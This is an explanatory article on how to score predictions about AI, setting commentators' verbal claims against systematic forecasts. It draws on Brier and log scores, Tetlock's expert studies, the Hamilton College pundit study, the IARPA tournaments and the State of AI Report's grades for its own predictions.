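# How reliable is informed commentary about AI, compared with systematic forecasts?

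## What is compared, and how predictions are scored

Public predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) take two forms. Columnists, newsletter writers, researchers and company leaders describe what they expect in words. Forecasting tournaments, online platforms and surveys collect numbers, usually the probability that an event will occur by a given date, and an organiser later checks them against what happened. A horizon of one to three years suits a comparison because the field changes a good deal in that time and people can still look up who was right. The comparison is difficult because most commentary contains nothing that can be scored.

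### Commentary and systematic forecasts

In a systematic forecast, the forecaster states a probability or another number, sets a deadline, and accepts a test that will settle the question. The decision under that test is called the question's resolution, and the forecast is then scored. Commentary means opinion pieces, newsletters, interviews and news analysis in which people predict what will happen, mostly in words and with no scoring rule.

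*Nine AI predictions for 2026*, from Transformer, a newsletter on AI and politics, contains a typical piece of commentary. One of its headlines predicts that the AI industry's new super PAC (a US political committee that can raise and spend without limit) "won't be as successful as it hopes", because the committee, Leading the Future, faces a well-funded rival. The prediction has a rough deadline, the year 2026, but no probability and no measure of success. A forecaster on the same subject would have to write something like, "There is a 60% probability that fewer than half of the candidates whom Leading the Future backs in the November 2026 elections will win, according to the certified results." Anybody could score that forecast after the election, though the newsletter's writer could fairly object that a committee can win seats and still fail to get the laws it wants.

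Many predictions fall between informal commentary and systematic forecasts. The columnist Matthew Yglesias attached percentages to 25 predictions for 2021, so his list differs from systematic forecasts only in where it appeared. The *AI 2027* scenario includes numbers and dates in a story, and readers have to decide which of them to treat as forecasts. In *25 Predictions for 2025*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) gave no percentage for his claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can match people across most intellectual work) would not arrive that year, but he labeled it "high confidence".

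The annual State of AI Report (2026) comes closer still. Each edition ends with about ten predictions, each with a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and the next edition grades them. One prediction in its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule that assigns liability for purchases by AI agents. Anyone can check in 2027 whether that happened, but the report gives no probability for it, so readers can't tell how confident the writers were.

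### Hit rates and base rates

The simplest measure of a record is the hit rate:

hit rate = predictions that came true ÷ predictions made

The percentage of predictions that prove correct ignores difficulty, which depends largely on the base rate, or how often events of the same kind happen. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996) pools the results in *The Finley Affair* and reports that 96.6% of the 2,803 forecasts were correct. Within two months of Finley's publication, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a person who wrote "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time, because tornadoes occurred on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions.

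Finley was therefore correct less often than if he had forecast "no tornado" every time. But his forecasts did show some skill. He predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, while random predictions at the same frequency would have been right about twice (100 × 51 ÷ 2,803 = 1.8). Gilbert proposed a measure that gives credit only for correct predictions beyond those expected by chance. Finley's forecasts scored 0.216 on it, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

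An AI commentator who predicts every year that no large laboratory will collapse and no parliament will ban chatbots can also have a high hit rate. The State of AI Report notes that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark for its own record, since most of its predictions concern events with low base rates, and always predicting that nothing unusual will happen would score well.

(Meteorologists use "hit rate" for something else, namely the share of the events that occurred which the forecaster had predicted, as the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research of the World Meteorological Organization defines it. Finley's figure on that definition is 28 out of 51, or 55%.)

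### Scores for probabilities

Once a forecaster states probabilities, a finer measure becomes possible. The most common is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the measure in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice today's. Old and new figures can be compared directly only if they use the same version.

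Brier's worry was that forecasters learn to play the scoring system. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, from an online forecasting platform, shows how easily this happens under a naive rule that simply awards the probability given to whatever occurred. Take the chance of rolling a six with a fair die. A forecaster who states the honest 17% averages 0.72 points under that rule, and one who states a false 5% averages 0.80. A scoring rule is "proper" if nobody can improve their expected score by stating something other than what they believe, and "strictly proper" if stating anything else makes it worse. A line of algebra shows that the Brier score qualifies. If the event's real probability is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

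q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) is uncertainty that remains whatever probability the forecaster states. The other term is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

The log score is the main alternative. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

log score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

The logarithmic score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. Many statisticians reverse the sign, so that lower is better. Both the Brier and logarithmic scores are strictly proper. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

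The log and Brier scores differ most on confident mistakes. By Metaculus's figures, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 on the log score if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, which is why Metaculus accepts only forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. The Brier score is far more lenient. If an event has a true probability of 0.1%, the formula above gives both a flat "never" and a cautious 0.3% an expected score of about 0.001, nearly all of it from uncertainty that no forecast can remove. The part that depends on the forecast, (p − q)², is 0.001² for "never" and 0.002² for 0.3%, so "never" scores very slightly better. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules (2021)* gives the general result that 0% has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than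 twice the true probability. This makes the Brier score awkward for questions about rare disasters, including AI ones. Waghmare and Ziegel also point out that two proper scoring rules may rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is.

Calibration is a separate measure. A forecaster is well calibrated if things given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is valuable but easy to achieve. A person who learns that one startup in ten fails within a year, and then says 10% for every startup, will be calibrated without distinguishing any startup from the rest. Brier pointed out that a good match between stated and observed frequencies is not enough to show that forecasts are useful, because the most useful ones are generally those near 0% or 100%.

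Timing affects all of these scores, because a probability given the week before a deadline is usually easier to get right than one given a year ahead. A prediction in a column is fixed on the date it is published, while a forecaster on a platform can revise. Metaculus averages the score over the life of the question, so an early error keeps lowering the score until the forecaster revises it.

### Skill, with two commentators

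Since a Brier score also falls when the questions are easy, a fair comparison needs a reference. Skill is the improvement over a simple reference forecast on the same questions:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference's Brier score)

A score of 0 means the forecast did as well as the reference, 1 means it was perfect, and a negative score means it did worse than the reference. The reference might be the base rate or a no-change forecast, which predicts that the present state will persist.

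Two invented commentators each make predictions about ten events. Commentator A calls all ten certain. Events like these happen 95% of the time, and nine of the ten happen. Commentator B gives each event a 50% chance. Events like these happen 10% of the time, and five of the ten happen.

| | Commentator A | Commentator B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 100% | 50% |
| Base rate | 95% | 10% |
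| Events that happened | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 50% |
| Commentator's Brier score | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Brier score for always stating the base rate | 0.0925 | 0.41 |
| Skill | −0.08 | 0.39 |

A's penalty is 0 on each of the nine correct calls and 1 on the error, a mean of 0.10. Always saying 95% would have given a penalty of 0.0025 on each of the nine and 0.9025 on the tenth, a mean of 0.0925, so A's 90% hit rate shows no skill. B's penalty is 0.25 on every question. Always saying 10% would have given 0.81 on each of the five that happened and 0.01 on each of the others, a mean of 0.41, so B's 50% hit rate does show skill. The log score supports the same conclusions. B averages −0.69 against −1.20 for the 10% base rate, and A's penalty is infinite because A was certain and wrong once.

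B could not tell which of the ten long shots would happen, but knew that as a group they had become far likelier than usual. Brier wanted forecasters to receive credit for recognising that conditions have departed from normal, even when they cannot distinguish one occasion from another.

A real columnist's skill score can mislead when it is based on few predictions. If A's ten events are independent, there is a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) that all of them happen. A's Brier score would then be 0 and A's skill a perfect 1, even though the predictions were just as empty. B's result is harder to get by luck. If ten independent events each had a true probability of 10%, five or more would happen about once in 600 tries. But AI events are often not independent, because one strong new model can settle several questions at once. The World Meteorological Organization's working group warns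 that skill scores are unstable in small data sets, and that rarer events need larger ones.

The other caution is that a fair reference must be a forecast somebody could have written down at the time. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location (2026)*, a paper on weather prediction, uses a common shortcut in which the reference's Brier score is p(1 − p), with *p* the base rate. The shortcut is exact only if events in the scored set happen at that rate. If a grader takes *p* from B's own results, where half the events happened, the reference's score becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and B's skill drops from 0.39 to zero. That comparison is unfair because nobody knew beforehand that half the events would happen. Metaculus offers two other references. Its Baseline score compares each forecast on a yes-or-no question with a flat 50%, which would give B a score of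 zero, and its Peer score compares each forecast with everyone else's on the same question.

Skill also has a technical defect. The review *Forecasting (2020)* lists it among the commonly used measures that are not proper, so it is better for judging a finished record than for rewarding forecasters.

### Turning words into scores

Graders can't apply these calculations directly to a statement such as "companies will be disappointed with AI agents this year". They can convert it into a number in three ways, each of which distorts the record differently.

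Graders can assign a probability to the words and compute a Brier score, but the probability is the grader's own. Marcus's "high confidence" that AGI would not arrive in 2025 gets a Brier score of 0.04 if a grader reads it as 80% and 0.0001 if the reading is 99%; had AGI arrived, the scores would have been 0.64 and 0.98. Small differences in reading can even change whether a commentator's skill is negative or positive. If a grader reads Commentator A's ten flat statements as certainties, the skill is −0.08. It rises to zero if they are read as 95%, on the theory that nobody who writes "will" means 100%, and to about 0.03 if they are read as 90%. If Commentator B had written "this will happen" about the same ten long shots and a grader took that as certainty, the Brier score would be 0.50 and the skill −0.22, although readers would have had the same valuable list of events to watch. A grader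 who already knows the outcomes may also unintentionally read more confidence into the errors. Fixing the conversion from words to probabilities before looking at the results helps, and so does reporting the score under several conversions.

Counting right and wrong avoids the translation, but it brings back the problems with base rates and ignores confidence. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers (2023)* explains that this zero–one score depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score. The result also depends on how partial successes are counted. The State of AI Report graded its ten predictions from 2025 as two hits, five partials and three misses. Its hit rate is 20% if only full hits count and 45% if each partial earns half a point.

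The remaining method is to write out the opposite of the prediction and ask which of the two fits events better, as one critic did with Marcus's predictions for 2024. It is good at exposing claims without content. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, complain that it isn't useful to say "AI is going to change everything", and writing out the opposite shows why. "AI will leave something unchanged" is true, but nobody who believes the original claim would feel refuted by it.

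For claims that do have content, the score depends on how the grader defines the opposite. The newsletter's claim that "the super PAC won't be as successful as it hopes" is favored because its opposite, that the super PAC will match or exceed its hopes, is a demanding standard. Narrow predictions are harder to get right. If someone predicts that a company will release between seven and ten models, the opposite covers every other number, and a result of eleven counts against the prediction as much as a result of fifty. Precise writers therefore tend to do worse on this test than vague writers with the same knowledge.

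### Why AI is a hard case

All these measures require people to agree on what happened, and in AI they often cannot. Many dated questions refer to a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare their systems. If the maintainers withdraw or correct the benchmark before the deadline, whoever resolves the question must void it or pick a substitute. The definitions of terms can also change. When Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025, he added that people would go on weakening its definition, or would define it in financial terms. In effect, he was predicting a dispute over how to resolve his own forecast. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) recalls three claims by company leaders about 2025: Elon Musk's that chatbots would become smarter than humans, Sam Altman's that fully autonomous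 AIs would enter the workforce, and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of all software code by the end of the year. It concludes that none had come true. That is probably right, but the claims as the article reports them have a date and no agreed test. Testing Amodei's, for example, would require a count of all the world's code, which nobody keeps.

Strict deadlines can also make a useful prediction count as a miss. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded the prediction a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. Its 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than a billion dollars training a single model was also a miss after one year, though the report later said events had overtaken it. The report defends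 its strict deadlines with good reason, because a grader who accepts late predictions will end up accepting nearly every prediction of more and bigger AI. But a reader in 2018 deciding whether to worry about chip supply would have been better off believing the prediction that was later graded a miss. Giving a probability for each of several dates, say 20% by the end of 2019 and 60% by the end of 2022, would have let the grader score the direction and the timing separately.

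## Pundits and forecasters outside AI

Researchers have scored predictions about politics and economics for far longer than predictions about AI. Political and economic predictions are also easier to score, because people mostly agree on who won an election or whether a war broke out. The results of this research are the usual reason given for distrusting pundits, though the studies differ widely in whom they tested and how.

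### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected and scored experts' predictions from 1984 to 2003. He decided to test experts after hearing renowned specialists on the Soviet Union contradict one another with complete confidence. He recruited 284 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts, journalists and others, who averaged more than 12 years in their specialties, according to A Medley of Potpourri's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). They agreed to take part only after he promised them anonymity.

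Tetlock graded these people on their answers to his own questions, not on what they had published. Each question had three possible outcomes, and they divided ten points among the three according to how likely each seemed. In an example from Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, the outcomes are GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Giving the middle range six points means forecasting it at 60%. The study collected 82,361 such estimates, three per question, which is probably why other accounts mention "some 28,000" predictions. The format left no vague wording to interpret. It also defined "chance" as choosing each option a third of the time, which Tetlock pictured as a chimpanzee throwing darts at the three.

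Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock write in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models were more accurate than all three.

One reason was that experts expected too much change. According to CXO Advisory, an investment research site that summarises the book chapter by chapter, forecasters overestimated the probability of change and underestimated that of the status quo, and specialists did this more than people forecasting outside their own field. Reason's *Study Finds Liberal Pundits More Accurate Than Conservatives* gives some of the worst figures. Optimists gave 65% to good outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bad outcomes that happened 12% of the time. A forecast of 70% for events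 that happen 12% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.44 (0.58² + 0.12 × 0.88), which is worse than the 0.15 that the chimpanzee's forecast of one-third would score on the same events.

In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins discusses the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock judged the experts too harshly. Tetlock avoided questions with obvious answers, on which the experts would easily have beaten random guessing. Caplan is right that "barely better than chance" describes the experts' performance on hard questions and reveals little about their knowledge in general. But the extrapolation rule, which needed no expertise on any country, did slightly better than the experts on the same questions.

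Collins reads the result as showing that experts are bad at forecasting and other people are worse. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock called it a "dangerous misreading" to use his book as a reason for ignoring experts. Tetlock and Gardner think that knowledge improves forecasts up to about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*, and that doctorates and professorships add very little after that.

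### One big idea or many small ones

The experts' average accuracy hid a difference between two kinds of thinker. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's names for them, calling those who know one big thing hedgehogs and those who know many things foxes. Hedgehogs applied a single analytical tool to every subject and often called outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes drew on several approaches and doubted their own conclusions. Gardner and Tetlock report that hedgehogs were more likely to write "moreover" and foxes "however". Hedgehogs were less accurate than random guessing, while foxes were more accurate and sometimes beat the extrapolation rule, though never by much. Political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information did not separate good forecasters from bad ones.

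John Cochrane, a finance professor, defended the hedgehogs in the same Cato Unbound exchange. He argued that economists mostly make conditional forecasts, about what will follow if a government adopts some policy, and that a few firm principles help more with these than a wide range of tools. His example was Milton Friedman, who argued from simple logic in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down, and was right when most of his colleagues were wrong. Tetlock replied that Cochrane's idea was worth testing but that this would be hard, because forecasters whose predictions fail can always say the government did not adopt quite the policy they had in mind. He also doubted the idea, because he had seen no sign that experts predict policy changes any better than they predict the consequences.

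Friedman is a good example of a successful hedgehog, but he was chosen with hindsight. A reader in 1968 would have had to pick him out from many other hedgehogs who were equally sure.

### Fame and accuracy

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock describes a "perversely inverse relationship" between his indicators of good judgment and the qualities that the media prize in pundits. His statistical finding is narrower: forecasters who were more prominent in the media tended to be more overconfident. Producers may invite confident people, or attention may make people confident, and the correlation doesn't establish which. Tetlock emphasizes the first explanation. He says in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that diffidence is the wrong strategy for an expert who wants media attention.

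Overconfident people can also build a reputation on a few memorable successes. Tetlock told WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs made more of the spectacular correct calls but did worse on average. The pessimists' figures suggest how this can happen. Someone who issues a hundred confident warnings, 12 of which come true, has 12 successes to remind people of, and the audience rarely hears about the other 88.

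Robin Hanson, an economist who promotes prediction markets, thinks audiences don't much mind if pundits forecast badly. He argued in Cato Unbound that people follow pundits to be entertained and educated, and to associate with someone impressive. He mentions a large media firm near Washington that abandoned a project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers were not interested. If he is right, a low accuracy score doesn't necessarily mean a columnist is doing the job badly. Tetlock partly agrees, saying that political experts are very good at posing questions and imagining possible futures. But none of this gives readers a reason to rely on the same columnist for a forecast.

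Tetlock's findings apply only indirectly to commentary. His experts gave anonymous, numerical answers to questions he had chosen, whereas columnists choose their own subjects and wording and can avoid a question.

### The Hamilton College study

*Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air*, a study by five Hamilton College students (Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues), tested predictions that 26 pundits made in public between September 2007 and December 2008. That period included Barack Obama's election and the financial crisis. The students drew the names at random from 22 of the most widely read US newspaper columnists and 36 people who had appeared at least five times on the three big Sunday political talk shows. They replaced anyone who had made fewer than five testable predictions.

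For each columnist, the students read a random sample of columns, usually 20. For each television guest, they read every appearance up to a limit of 20. They used a dictionary of predictive phrases to rate each prediction from 1 (it will not happen) to 5 (it certainly will), with 3 for a hedge. Two students coded every pundit separately and then agreed on a final list. They dropped "if" predictions whose condition never came about. Each pundit's score was

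score = 10 × (right − wrong) ÷ all predictions

The economist Paul Krugman had 15 predictions right, 1 wrong and 1 hedged, for a score of 8.2. The columnist Cal Thomas had the lowest score, −8.7, with 1 right and 14 wrong.

The paper reports that six of the 26 did significantly better than a coin flip, four did significantly worse, and the other 16 were not significantly different from one. It concludes that pundits in general are no better than a coin flip. Hamilton College's press release, *Pundits as Accurate as Coin Toss According to Study*, puts that conclusion in its headline, but it counts nine better, two worse and 14 neither, for a total of 25 rather than 26.

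The individual results don't support the headline. They add up to 229 predictions right, 130 wrong and 77 hedged, or 436 in all, compared with 472 in the press release. The students' significance test also counted hedges as misses. It therefore rated the columnist George Will, with 18 right, 14 wrong and 16 hedged, as significantly worse than a coin flip, although he was right more often than wrong when he took a position. When hedges are excluded, seven pundits did significantly better than a coin flip and two did significantly worse (two-sided test, 5% level), while the other 17 had made too few predictions to tell. Together, the 26 pundits were right 64% of the time when they took a position (229 of 359).

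Beating a coin toss is still no evidence of skill, because the pundits chose what to predict. David Brooks got credit for predicting that new financial oversight would follow the crisis, and Maureen Dowd for saying that the United States would have a huge number of troops in Iraq for a long time. The students acknowledge that many of the successful predictions were easy, and a forecaster who knew only the base rates might have matched the 64%.

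The score also doesn't adjust for the number of predictions a person made. Wheaton (2011) points out in *How Accurate Is Your Pundit* that Kathleen Parker, who got four of six predictions right, ranks above Nancy Pelosi, who got 20 of 27 right.

Three traits were associated with accuracy: liberal politics, having no law degree, and making unconditional predictions. Age, sex, race and years in journalism made no measurable difference. The students also found that predictions stated flatly came true more often than ones softened with "probably", which is hard to reconcile with Tetlock's description of overconfident hedgehogs. Perhaps pundits reserve "will" for things that are nearly certain. The result on conditional predictions is slight evidence against Cochrane's view, though Sunday talk shows are very different from Friedman's lecture.

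None of these traits is a good basis for choosing a commentator. The students put 30 variables into the regression, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two would look significant by chance. The finding about lawyers rests on eight people. The liberal advantage is statistically much stronger, but the sample covers a single election that Democrats won comfortably. The advantage survived when the students removed predictions about the November vote, but the same 16 months included a financial collapse under a Republican president, which favored his critics on the economy as well. The students suggest that conservatives might have done better between 2000 and 2007.

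Many of the predictions repeat one another, so the sample is smaller than it looks. Senator Lindsey Graham, a close ally of the Republican candidate John McCain, made 41 predictions and got 27 wrong, many of them versions of the claim that McCain would win. Howard Wolfson kept predicting victory for Hillary Clinton because he was her communications director. Marking such statements as failed forecasts is a little unfair, because they were meant to rally voters, and the same applies to company leaders who talk about their own products. But viewers who believed Graham two days before the election were misinformed, whatever his purpose was. Coding the predictions by hand also kept the study small. Graders of a magazine and a podcast have since eased that limit by using language models.

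### The IARPA tournaments

Tetlock's first study had measured people working alone. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, wanted to find out how much forecasters could improve. From 2011 to 2015 it ran a tournament in which five research teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives the example of whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. IARPA scored the forecasts with Brier's original formula.

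Many people doubt that a probability means anything for a one-off event. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) mentions the opposing view that every event is unique in some respect and that the answer depends on which class of events one compares it with. A forecasting tournament doesn't have to settle this question. If one person's 80% forecasts come true more reliably than another's over hundreds of one-off events, the probabilities contain information.

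The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It recruited thousands of volunteers over the internet. Tetlock and Gardner (2015) report in *Superforecasting* that it beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. For scale, a forecaster who always gave 70% to the outcome that occurred would have to give it about 81% to cut their Brier score by 60%.

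Each year the project grouped the most accurate 2% of its volunteers into teams and called them superforecasters. Some of them must have been lucky, but about 70% kept their rank on the following year's questions, compared with the roughly 2% who would have done so by luck alone.

Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, break the advantage down:

| What the project did | Approximate gain in accuracy |
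|---|---|
| Trained people in probability and common biases | 10% over no training |
| Had people work in teams or trade in prediction markets | 10% over working alone |
| Combined forecasts by a statistical formula | 35% over a plain average |

The first two figures may be less reliable than the third. Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) question the statistical conclusions about both in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, arguing that other differences in method were not controlled for.

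The formula gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the combined forecast away from 50%, which is called extremizing. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, see entirely separate evidence, and each arrive at 70%. Each one's evidence favors the event by 7 to 3. Together, the evidence favors it by 49 to 9, which is 84%. If both had read the same article, the right answer would still be 70%. The size of the adjustment should therefore depend on how diverse the forecasters' viewpoints are, as Tetlock explained to 80,000 Hours. This gain is the largest of the three, and a columnist writing alone cannot get it.

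The tournament's questions were selected, as they were in Tetlock's earlier study. IARPA chose ones for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. That was sensible for telling good forecasters from mediocre ones, but it probably makes the gap between them look wider than it would over a full range of questions, including obvious ones. The tournament also provides little evidence about how well people forecast events with a one-in-a-hundred chance.

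IARPA's tournament compared organised forecasting with the unaided guesses of other volunteers, and did not test pundits either. Newspaper columnists did not have to enter, and Gardner and Tetlock suggest that famous ones would be reluctant to, since they could lose their reputations and would have little to gain. They expect pundits will find it harder to go on as before if such contests become well known and respected.

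### Politics and a technology with trends

All this evidence comes from politics and economics, and its most robust result is hard to apply to AI. In Tetlock's study, a rule that predicted more of the same beat the experts. In politics, "more of the same" usually means that the government stays in office and borders don't move. In AI, it can mean either that next year's systems will be about as good as this year's or that they will keep improving at the current rate. For a quantity that doubles every year, a no-change forecast will be half the true value after 12 months. The pundits who overpredicted change in politics might therefore do rather well on such a quantity, and cautious ones badly. A hedgehog whose one big idea is that the trend will continue will appear skilled until the trend ends.

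Expertise may also help forecasters more in some technical subjects. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following decades. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

Many questions about AI are political, such as whether a legislature will pass a law, a court will rule against a company or a chief executive will lose their job. Tetlock and IARPA asked questions of this kind, so their results should apply with little adjustment. Those results are a weaker guide to benchmark scores and other measures of what AI systems can do, where even superforecasters have underestimated progress.

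## AI commentators who grade themselves

A few commentators on AI publish grades for their old predictions each year. Their records are closer to ordinary commentary than Tetlock's experiments were, because the writers chose their own subjects and wording. But they also graded themselves, and most of the records are short.

### The State of AI Report

The State of AI Report has graded 69 one-year predictions from its 2018 to 2025 editions. It counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial counts as half a hit. A partial was right about the direction but failed on some condition, such as the size of the event or the company involved.

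| Edition | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Full hits only | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
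| All | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

The 2025 set scores by far the worst when only full hits count, and close to the bottom when partial hits get half credit. Its misses included predictions that a video game generated in real time would become the year's most-watched title on the streaming site Twitch and that "AI neutrality" would emerge as a foreign-policy doctrine. The writers may have graded two of the five partial hits too soon. One was that opposition to data centers would sway some of the November 2026 elections, but the report came out before the vote. The other depended on the Supreme Court striking down an executive order against state AI laws, which it had not done by then.

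Ten predictions reveal very little about a forecaster in any case. The Wilson method, a standard way to put a margin of error on a percentage from a small sample, gives the range of underlying hit rates that fit a result reasonably well:

(h + z²/2n ± z√(h(1 − h)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *h* is the observed hit rate, *n* is the number of predictions, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Two hits in ten give a range of about 6% to 51%, which is consistent with a writer who is nearly always wrong or one who is right half the time. For 33 hits in 69, the range is about 36% to 59%. Ten predictions drawn at random from the 69 would contain two hits or fewer about 6% of the time, so one such bad year among eight editions is not very surprising.

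The formula assumes that the predictions are independent, and some clearly were not. The 2021 edition predicted a wave of takeovers among AI chip startups, and the 2022 edition predicted that a prominent one would close or sell cheaply. Both predictions were wrong because the startups held out longer than the writers expected. The true ranges are therefore somewhat wider.

The writers also compared topics in July 2026, before they had graded the 2025 set. With half credit, they scored 75% on industry and 63% on research, but only 44% on hardware and 38% on both geopolitics and investment. (Their text gives the total as 59 predictions, but their table adds up to 57. The table omits a miss labeled "Tools" and a hit labeled "Talent".) They conclude that they are better at predicting what the technology and its builders will do than what dealmakers and governments will do within a year.

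That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Geopolitics and investment contain only four predictions each, and the six on policy, which also concern governments, scored 67%. Even pooling the topics gives small samples, with 16 full hits in 26 predictions for the strong topics (industry and research) and 5 in 16 for the weak ones (hardware, geopolitics and investment). By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time, and the writers chose the comparison after seeing the results.

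They give three explanations for their misses. The main one is timing, which some of the misses support. In 2021 they predicted that Anthropic would publish work good enough to make it a third pole of AGI research, which was wrong after a year but now looks right. But in a growing field, many predictions come true eventually, so it is easy to blame a miss on timing. They could test this explanation by publishing the date each missed prediction came true and the number that never did.

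The second explanation is that they underestimated how long a good story can keep investors interested. They expected investment in humanoid robots to trail off, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion in 2025. The third is that they sometimes picked the right trend but the wrong company, as when they expected Apple's research to drive the spread of AI that runs on personal devices. Readers might reasonably trust the trend in such a prediction more than the company named, although naming a company often makes the prediction checkable.

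### Were the events improbable?

The writers defend their 48% hit rate by arguing that a coin flip is the wrong comparison for events that seldom happen. The strength of this defense depends on how unlikely the events were. If well-informed outsiders would have given the 69 events an average chance of 25%, about 17 should have happened, so 33 is an outstanding result. With an average of 45%, the expected number rises to about 31, and the record shows almost no skill. Since the range for the underlying hit rate starts at 36%, the defense is convincing only if the average was below roughly a third.

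Many of the predicted events did look unlikely. In 2024 the State of AI Report's writers predicted that an open-source model would beat OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests, and DeepSeek-R1 did so within three months. *The Calls We Got Right* (2026) singles this out as their most difficult success.

At least five other predictions, however, were that things would stay roughly as they were:

- No self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019. (Waymo, the leader, drove 1.45 million.)
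- Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm.
- Global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments.
- Nvidia's challengers would make no real dent in its position.
- Deep learning would continue to dominate the field.

The first four were hits and the last was a partial hit. The record doesn't depend on them, since 29 of the other 64 (45%) were also hits. But they show that not every prediction on the list was "improbable". The 2018 prediction that a laboratory in China would make a significant research breakthrough wasn't improbable either, since it would have been hard to get wrong.

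To show that their predictions took skill, AI commentators who grade themselves would have to publish a reference probability for each prediction before the outcome is known. Because a writer can call any prediction a long shot, the reference should come from a prediction market, a panel of forecasters or a count of comparable events. The commentators should also publish their own probabilities, which would show whether they are calibrated. Once the outcomes are known, anyone could use both sets of probabilities to calculate the commentators' skill.

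Their website already lets readers vote on the nine open predictions for 2027, and a tally saved before the deadline could serve as a crude baseline. It would work for the prediction that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of a leading laboratory's closed model. It would work less well for the prediction that reads, in full, "AGI 2027," because that doesn't define AGI.

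### Generous grades

The report gives a reason for each verdict, so readers can check the grading. Some of the verdicts are generous. In 2021 the writers predicted that small hybrid models would match the best score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters. The best score was 90.88%, by a model with 2.44 billion parameters. They counted the prediction as correct because of a model that scored 89.53% with 475 million parameters, although that score was lower than the best and the model had about a fifth of the parameters, not a tenth.

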